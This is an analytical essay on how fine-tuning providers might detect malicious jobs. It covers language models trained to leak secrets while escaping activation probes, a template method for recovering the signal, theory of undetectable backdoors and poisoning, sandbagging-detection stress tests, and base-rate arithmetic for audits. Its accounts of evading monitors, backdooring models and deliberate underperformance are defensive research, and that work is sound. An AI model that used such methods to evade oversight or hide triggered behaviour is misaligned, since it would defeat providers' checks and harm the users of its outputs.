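The models leaked more reliably after escaping the probes than before, perhaps partly because the researchers had cut the original training short. Most of them lost little ability, with all losses measured against the untouched base model. A provider would notice Ministral's 19-point drop in mathematics, but Phi-4 lost less than models often lose in innocent fine-tuning.

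The result for the neural network is more worrying, because the researchers never trained the models against that probe. A defender therefore can't rely on keeping the type of probe secret. However, both probes read the same compressed activations and predict the same description of the secret, so a detector that used other evidence might have done better. Enlarging the network made little difference, except on Phi-4, where a very wide network detected the leak.

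This result may matter less to a fine-tuning provider because the escape required control of the training process, which an API customer lacks. Westphal and colleagues did not test whether a customer could do the same through data alone.

The other limit is the rule for counting an escape. The probes had to find a high score at every layer, so a model escaped if its score fell low enough at just one. The researchers argue from the scores at each layer that the evasion isn't confined to one. Counting escapes under a looser rule would test this better and show how much of the result depends on the strict rule. A looser rule need not produce many more false alarms. Suppose the probe examines four layers, and the base model exceeds the threshold at each of them in 5% of tests. It then exceeds an average of 0.2 thresholds per test, so a rule that requires high scores at three or more layers would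 flag it in at most 0.2/3, or 6.7%, of tests, even if the layers' scores are correlated. Flagging a model for a high score at any single layer could raise the rate to 20%.

### Recovering the signal with a fixed template

Westphal and colleagues then detected all five models again, using the same two kinds of probe on different prompts. They built the new prompts from one fixed sentence, "Can you help me [DO] my [THING]?", and changed only the words in brackets. They started with 2,000 varied prompts and replaced 250 more at each step with prompts of this form. The secret became easier to recover as the share of template prompts rose, and eventually both probes clearly separated the evasive models from their base models.

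The models were still leaking during this test. The attacker could recover the whole secret from between 52% and 77% of the answers to template prompts, only slightly less often than with varied prompts. If the models had leaked only in response to varied prompts, the check would have failed, because the answers to template prompts would not have contained the secret.

A toy example shows why fixed wording might help. Suppose a model stores a secret bit *s* as a number *r*, which equals *s* when the question is formal and 1 − *s* when it is casual. If half the test prompts are formal, *r* is 1 half the time whatever the secret is, so a probe that reads only *r* cannot recover *s*. If all the prompts are formal, *r* always equals *s*, and the same probe works. A probe that also used the wording could succeed on mixed prompts, but with thousands of different wordings it would need many more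 examples.

The paper generalises this idea in a theorem. Let *S* be the secret and *C* the ordinary content of the answer. The theorem divides the model's activations into a part *N* that depends only on how the prompt is worded and a remainder *R*. *H*(*A*|*B*) is the uncertainty about *A*, in bits, that remains once *B* is known, and *I*(*S*;*R*|*C*) is the number of bits that *R* reveals about the secret once the content is known. The theorem makes three assumptions:

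1. *R* determines the content, so *H*(*C*|*R*) = 0.
2. The model still transmits the secret, so all the activations together leave little doubt about it: *H*(*S*|*R*,*N*,*C*) ≤ *δ*.
3. Wording adds little variation: *H*(*N*|*R*,*C*) ≤ *η*, where *η* is less than *H*(*S*|*C*) − *δ*.

It follows that

*I*(*S*;*R*|*C*) ≥ *H*(*S*|*C*) − *η* − *δ* > 0.

If the other variation is small enough, a secret that the model is still transmitting must show in the rest of its activations. This is because someone who knew both *R* and *N* would have at most *δ* bits of uncertainty left about the secret. Not knowing *N* adds at most *η* bits, so someone who knew only *R* would have at most *η* + *δ*. If the secret had more uncertainty than that to begin with, *R* must contain at least the difference in information about it.

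In the experiment, a secret of four characters, each chosen from 95, has about 26.3 bits of uncertainty. For a model that gets 98.7% of the 32 transmitted bits right, *δ* is at most about 3.2 bits. If a template removed all variation in wording, *R* would have to reveal at least 23 bits of the secret. A choice among 2,000 equally likely wordings adds only 11 bits of variation, so *R* would still have to reveal about 12.

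By the same calculation, the varied prompts probably satisfy the theorem too, since their wording could account for 23 bits only if there were about nine million different wordings. If so, *R* contained information about the secret even in the tests where the probes failed. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a probe fitted to 1,600 answers can extract that information. The toy example probably explains the recovery better than the theorem does: fixed wording leaves the probe with a simpler rule to learn.

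The division into *R* and *N* is also an idealisation. Westphal and colleagues assume that an untouched model's *R* reflects almost nothing but content, yet their base models revealed a good deal about the secret when it was the only thing that changed between prompts. A template that is too narrow could therefore make every model look suspicious. The researchers guarded against this by running the base model on the same prompts, but they didn't test models fine-tuned for harmless purposes, which might also score higher on a template. They also point out that even if a model met their standard for evasion perfectly, a detector that could read all the activations, including *N*, might still recover the secret.

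Nobody appears to have published a test of an attacker who also adapts to the template check. Such an attacker would face a harder task, because the defender can write a new template after receiving the model. Whether the attacker could hide the secret under every plausible template is an open question, and all the prompts in the paper's test had the same form. The recovery is good evidence that a model can escape a probe on one set of prompts without escaping it on all of them, but it doesn't yet show that a detector can withstand an attacker who adapts to the detector after seeing it.

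### Triggers that questions cannot find

Cryptography suggests a more basic limit on what querying a model can reveal. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that someone who controls a model's training can plant a triggered behaviour that makes the altered model differ from the original only on inputs that no feasible amount of querying would find.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) models the problem as a game in which the attacker changes a function's output on a randomly chosen trigger and the defender has to recognise the trigger when it arrives. The defender can efficiently defend any class of functions that can be learned efficiently from examples. Under a cryptographic assumption, efficient defence is impossible for the class of all reasonably small circuits. However, the attacker in this game picks the altered function directly,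 which an API customer can't do.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker much closer to that customer, one whose trigger rule reaches the model only through labelled training examples. The rule classifies each input as a trigger or not. If training on *m* examples labelled by this rule produces a model that follows it on new inputs, a defender with *m* labelled examples can run the same training process and get an equally accurate copy of the rule. The attacker therefore cannot use this method to give the model a rule that such a defender could not learn.

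Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using triggers made of 16 numbers. One of the attacker's rules depended on a single secret position in the sequence, and the other on 16 secret weights, one for each position. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models followed the single-position rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models reconstructed it with 85% to 93% accuracy. On the 16-weight rule, both sides stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. The attacker's models had largely memorised their training examples of that rule but could not apply it to new inputs.

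The theorem assumes that the defender already has examples and knows which are triggers. Without them, the search can be very hard. Khilar notes that in one public competition, methods that searched a model for its triggers had a recall of about 0.16, roughly the same as randomly chosen sentences. Kaneko also tested the defender with examples from an existing search method, which was given the harmful output to look for. When the trigger consisted of one or two required strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. It needed about three times as many for three to eight strings, and for ten it usually failed even with 10,000.

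A fine-tuning provider is in a better position than most defenders because it has the file from which the model learned its trigger. Egler and colleagues found that an auditor needs the training data to ask useful questions. But the provider still has to work out which examples matter, and in a covert attack the harmful answers don't look harmful. Kaneko's proof also doesn't cover training inputs that the attacker selects using a secret key. An API customer can choose inputs this way, so the proof doesn't rule out every attack through data, although Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has achieved cryptographic hardness by doing so.

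### What a fair adaptive test would contain

A fair test of an API defence would begin by specifying the attacker precisely. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* provides a useful model, in which the attacker controls the data, the training objective and the optimisation, and knows the form of the detector but not the defender's innocent prompts or random seed. In a test of an API, the attacker should control only the training file and the settings that the service offers. The test should also fix the number of jobs the attacker may submit, the budget, and what the attacker learns from each rejection.

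Researchers could still run a stronger test in which the attacker trains directly against the detector. If the detector kept working, that would be very good evidence for it. If it failed, as the probes did, the result would show that an attacker who controls training can evade it, but not whether an attacker limited to a fine-tuning API could.

An attack should count as evading the detector only if it still works. The same paper considers only attackers whose backdoor still functions, because anyone can pass a detector by giving up the attack. Experimenters should use the attacker's key to measure how useful the coded answers are, or how often a leaked secret arrives intact. They should report detection results at several levels of usefulness, since an attacker may accept a weaker model for a better chance of passing.

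The innocent models used to test a detector need to be chosen as carefully as the malicious ones. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (2026) trained a probe to detect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. The probe perfectly separated a sandbagging adapter from the base model, and edits to the text did not prevent detection. But it also flagged 99.0% and 99.5% of the examples from two innocent adapters, because it had learned to detect fine-tuning rather than sandbagging.

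A better control in that study was an adapter trained on the same prompts as the sandbagging one, but with every answer correct. A probe trained to tell the two apart worked well within a single training run, with a false positive rate of at most 1.5%, but did not work on other runs. Adding innocent adapters from all three of the study's training recipes to the probe's training helped somewhat, but it passed only two of five tests, and the experimenters had required four. When they left out one of the recipes, the probe passed one test and its false positive rate reached 89.5%. An API test should therefore include a matching innocent job for each malicious one, trained several times, as well as kinds of innocent jobs that the detector has never seen.

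The defender should fix the detector's thresholds and its rule for combining layers before the attackers begin, and should tell the attackers what they are. The defender may keep its test prompts secret and replace them between rounds, as a real provider could. If the defender responds to a successful attack by adding a new check, the attackers should get another turn. Attackers have not yet had that turn against the template check.

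The attackers should also face all of the provider's checks at once. An attack that gets past a probe may leave obvious clues in the training file, and one that looks harmless in the file may leave a trace in the weights. Egler and colleagues suggest adding probes and comparisons of the model's internals to their auditor's tools. A test of that combination should include ciphers, sets of individually harmless examples and secret-leaking models, with at least one family of attacks that the defender did not prepare for.

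An evaluation should report the share of attackers who eventually succeed, as well as the share of jobs that the provider catches. Estimating the attackers' success rate requires many independent attackers. If 20 teams tried and all failed, the true success rate for such teams could still be as high as 14%.

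## From a detector's score to a provider's decision

A provider that inspects every fine-tuning job has to decide what to do about those its detector flags. If attacks are rare, most flagged jobs will come from honest customers, even when the detector is fairly good. The best published figures for judging whole jobs come from Egler and colleagues, whose auditing agent detected 56.2% of malicious jobs at a 1% false positive rate.

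### Rare attacks and frequent false alarms

Suppose a provider receives 100,000 jobs a year, of which 100 are malicious. The agent would flag about 56 of the malicious jobs and 1% of the 99,900 innocent ones, or 999, so only about 5% of its flags would be right. If 1,000 of the jobs were malicious, the agent would flag 562 of them and 990 innocent ones, and about 36% of its flags would be right.

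In general, if *m* is the share of jobs that are malicious, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

*md* / (*md* + (1 − *m*)*f*).

When *m* is small, lowering *f* helps far more than raising *d*. With 100 malicious jobs and a 1% false positive rate, only 9% of the agent's flags would be correct even if it caught every malicious job. For half the flags to be correct at the current detection rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.056%, or one innocent job in 1,800. At a 5% false positive rate, the agent detected 60.1% of malicious jobs, so loosening the threshold to that level would catch four more attacks but flag about 4,000 more innocent jobs.

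Passing the audit is only mildly reassuring. About one in 2,300 of the jobs that pass is malicious, compared with one in 1,000 of all jobs.

Providers do not appear to publish how many malicious jobs they receive, and the share of jobs that are malicious probably varies between groups of customers. Suppose 10,000 of the jobs come from new accounts and include 90 of the 100 attacks. About 34% of the flagged jobs from new accounts would then be attacks, compared with 0.6% of those from established accounts. A provider should therefore be much more suspicious of a new account than of an established one with the same score.

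### What 100 audits can establish

The 1% false positive rate comes from one false alarm in 100 audits. Even if those audits had covered 100 different customers chosen at random, the true rate could be as high as 4.7%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the provider in the example would flag about 4,650 innocent jobs, and only about 1% of its flags would be correct.

Egler and colleagues audited five innocent models 20 times each. The repeated audits show how consistently the agent judges those five models, but very little about how it would judge others. If the agent wrongly flagged some kinds of innocent job nearly every time, and those jobs made up 45% of a provider's business, a random sample of five jobs would still include none of them about 5% of the time. The audits could also overestimate the false-alarm rate, since the researchers deliberately chose some difficult innocent models,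 and ordinary customers' models may set off fewer alarms.

The researchers also set the threshold using the same 100 audits, which tends to overstate a detector's performance. The result is unstable. At a 1% false positive rate, the agent detected 56.2% of malicious jobs with all its tools and 4.2% without Python. At a 5% false positive rate, the two versions were almost equal, at 60.1% and 59.5%. Python helps with encoding and decoding messages, but a real 52-point improvement should not disappear at a slightly looser threshold. The gap at 1% more likely comes from a few benign models with unusually high scores.

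A provider would need to audit about 300 different innocent jobs without a false alarm to be confident that the false alarm rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to be confident that it is below 0.1%. The study's simpler audits cost $1 each, so 3,000 would cost a provider only $3,000, the price of 25 average fine-tuning jobs. Outside researchers would also have to pay for the fine-tuning, about $360,000 at the study's average price. This may be why published tests include so few innocent models.

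### Repeated attempts

If audits were independent, an attacker who submitted three jobs would get at least one past the agent 82% of the time (1 − 0.562³), and would need 2.3 attempts on average to succeed. At $120 a job, those attempts would cost about $270, or $120 if the provider followed Microsoft's practice of not charging for runs that its safety checks stop.

Closing the account after the first flag reduces the chance of success to 44% for an attacker with one account. Identity checks make it slower and more expensive to open another account, though an attacker might still borrow or steal one. OpenAI decided in May 2026 to stop admitting new organisations to fine-tuning, which has a similar effect because an attacker who loses access cannot regain it by registering a new organisation.

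Bans also affect honest customers. If false alarms were independent, a company that submitted 50 jobs a year would have about a 40% chance of at least one. Waiting for a second flag before closing an account would lower this company's risk of a ban to 9%, but would raise the attacker's chance of success with one account from 44% to 68%.

A detector's errors are unlikely to be independent, because it tends to make the same mistake on similar jobs. At the extreme, an agent might always catch 56.2% of attack designs and always miss the rest. An attacker who kept resubmitting one design would then have a 44% chance of succeeding, however many attempts they made, while an attacker who tried several designs would do better. False alarms would also fall repeatedly on the same few customers. That is hard on those customers, but a provider can fix it more easily, since it can review their work once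 and use the result next time.

The same job can also receive different verdicts. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer reported that a dataset for planning data analysis had passed OpenAI's safety evaluation and later failed with the same settings and random seed. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again. If verdicts vary by chance, an attacker may get a rejected file accepted by resubmitting it unchanged, so a provider should check new files against those it has already rejected.

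### Innocent customers with unsafe models

These calculations classify jobs by the customer's intent, but an honest customer can also end up with an unsafe model. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data, such as the public Alpaca dataset, could weaken a model's safeguards. They also showed that ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, could compromise the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI).

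The problem also occurs in models newer than GPT-3.5. The Kashmiri model that sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests in Egler and colleagues' audits was a version of GPT-4.1. They also cite *Benign Samples Matter!*, a 2025 paper by Guan and colleagues, which reports that training on unusual examples from harmless datasets can severely damage a model's safety. An honest customer might upload many such examples by chance, and the file could look much like one an attacker had assembled on purpose.

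The audit study handles this inconsistently. The agent's instructions tell it to consider whether the tuned model refuses harmful requests and whether its answers are specific enough to do damage. They don't ask it to judge the customer's motives, but the study's scoring depends on motive, because a high score for any of the five innocent models counts as a false positive even if the model has become less safe. Egler and colleagues say that a provider must not disrupt legitimate customers, but they make an exception for those who cause harm unintentionally, so by their standard some of the false positives are correct warnings.

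Suppose half of the 999 innocent jobs flagged in the first example had produced models with seriously weakened safeguards. Only 5% of the flagged jobs would come from attackers, but about 53% would have produced a model that the provider should not release as it is. The provider should therefore decide separately what to do about the model and the customer. The model's behaviour may be enough to justify holding it back, but the provider needs evidence that the harm was deliberate before closing the customer's account, such as a training file that teaches a cipher with no plausible business use.

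### What providers publish about their checks

Microsoft screens the training data and then tests the finished model in simulated conversations, checking both for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. These categories don't obviously include fraud or hacking. Customers cannot change the thresholds. If a customer pauses a job, Microsoft runs safety evaluations before making the partly trained model available, so pausing doesn't avoid the check.

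OpenAI tests the finished model in 13 categories, including hate, violence, self-harm and advice on illicit acts. It also appears to screen training files, since customers have complained on its forum that it rejected theirs as unsafe.

As of December 2025, Google Cloud's overview of Gemini tuning described no safety check on the training data or the tuned model, though Google may run checks it doesn't describe there. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes an optional automatic evaluation, but the customer chooses what it measures, such as fluency.

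Google gives more detail about how it monitors models in use. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* describes automated classifiers that look for abuse. If they find something suspicious, Google may log the customer's prompts, keep them for up to 90 days and have employees read them. It may then ask the customer for an explanation, and can suspend or close the account. Customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt from this logging by default. For some of the most capable models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Google logs all prompts and responses for up to 30 days, unless the customer has an approved exemption. These rules don't single out fine-tuned models.

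Google also offers filters that check a model's answers independently of the model. Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* describes them as robust against attempts to talk the model out of its safeguards, but says they sometimes block harmless content and miss harmful content. Their independence is useful when fine-tuning has weakened the model's refusals, because the fine-tuning doesn't change the filters.

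Amazon's Bedrock service, by contrast, does not store or review customers' prompts or the models' answers, according to AWS's *Responsible use*, a guide to the first version of its Nova models. Automatic moderation is still possible as the model runs, but an investigator cannot search past conversations for a code. AWS announced in *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025) that customers with an approved business need could adjust some of the moderation, but not controls such as those protecting children.

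All of these published checks depend on readable text. Providers screen the training data with the usual filter, and they run safety evaluations that prompt the tuned model without the attacker's key. They do not mention reading the tuned model's activations or comparing its output probabilities or weights with the base model's. They may do some of this privately, and would have good reason not to tell attackers.

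The companies give no false positive rates for their checks, but some customers have described what look like false alarms. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, Ayala (2025) wrote that Microsoft's data check had blocked training for a classifier because some examples contained violence. The organisation needed those examples, and its permission to change the content filters on its deployed models did not cover training. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, an OpenAI customer said that OpenAI had rejected a file as unsafe even though its public moderation tool flagged nothing at a very sensitive setting. We can't tell from such complaints how common false alarms are, and nobody outside the companies can check that the data was harmless.

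Access to fine-tuning has also narrowed. OpenAI is gradually closing its service, and as of May 2026 Microsoft offered tuning of GPT-5 only in a private preview. OpenAI's fine-tuning guide doesn't give a reason for the closure, and one customer, who quoted the company's notice in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, guessed that it might be to save money. The closure is therefore not good evidence that OpenAI considers fine-tuning too dangerous to sell.

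### Combining two detectors

A provider can require two detectors to agree before it flags a job, or flag a job when either one objects. Suppose it adds a second detector to Egler and colleagues' agent, with an invented detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. If the two make their errors independently, both flag 0.562 × 0.8, or 45%, of malicious jobs, and 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.05%, of innocent ones. At least one of them flags 1 − 0.438 × 0.2, or 91%, of malicious jobs, and 1 − 0.99 × 0.95, or 5.95%, of innocent ones. For 100,000 jobs with 100 attacks, the results are:

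| Rule for flagging a job | Malicious jobs flagged | Innocent jobs flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 56 | 999 | 5% |
| Second detector alone | 80 | 4,995 | 2% |
| Both must flag it | 45 | 50 | 47% |
| Either may flag it | 91 | 5,944 | 2% |

Requiring both detectors to agree misses 11 more attacks but avoids flagging about 950 innocent customers. This gain depends on the detectors' false alarms being independent. If the second detector also flagged every innocent job that the agent flags, the provider would still flag 999 innocent jobs but catch only 45 attacks, which is worse than using the agent alone. A model with accidentally weakened refusals could easily trigger two detectors that both test it with harmful questions. A weight comparison is more likely to make different mistakes from an auditor's, though an unusual language might cause false alarms in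 both. The second detector's false positive rate also has to be measured on innocently tuned models, which many of the probe experiments lacked.

Microsoft's two checks follow the "either" rule, because failing either one stops a job. The rule makes sense for catching openly harmful content, but each new check adds false alarms.

Requiring agreement can also save money if the cheaper detector runs first. In this example, the second detector would flag 5,075 jobs, so the provider would audit only those instead of all 100,000. At $1 an audit, the auditing cost would fall from $100,000 to about $5,000, and audits with every tool cost more than $1.

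### Responding to a flag

Rejecting every flagged job is simple, but a provider relying on the agent alone would reject about 18 innocent jobs for each attack it stopped. Rejection is easier to justify when the provider can show harmful answers from the finished model, because it can explain the problem without accusing the customer. An honest customer can then change the data and try again. The provider could also offer to retrain the model with added safety examples, which may repair accidental damage but did not stop the 2024 cipher attack.

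Human review can separate accidents from attacks. If each of the 1,055 flags took an hour, one reviewer would need about seven months, which a large company can afford. The quality of the evidence matters more than the reviewer's time. When an auditing agent has worked out a cipher and decoded a harmful answer, a reviewer can confirm the finding in minutes. A high score from a probe or a weight comparison gives the reviewer almost nothing to check, so the investigation has to start from the training file. Reviewers may also lack permission to read the customer's data, as the privacy terms at Google and Amazon suggest.

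Releasing a flagged model under closer monitoring avoids turning away an honest customer because of an unexplained score. Only about 1% of tuned models would need it, so the provider could afford a monitor that would be too expensive to run on everyone's traffic. Monitoring suits models with accidentally weakened refusals, since ordinary filters can read their harmful answers. It is much riskier for a model that may leak other people's secrets, or for a suspected cipher attack, where one useful answer may be all the attacker needs.

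Monitored release also lets the provider see how customers use flagged models. If it rejects every flagged job, it may never find out which customers were honest, and its estimate of the false positive rate will not improve. Releasing a random sample of the less dangerous cases would help it measure that rate on real customers. But a period without observed misuse would be weak evidence of innocence, because an attacker who suspected monitoring could wait.
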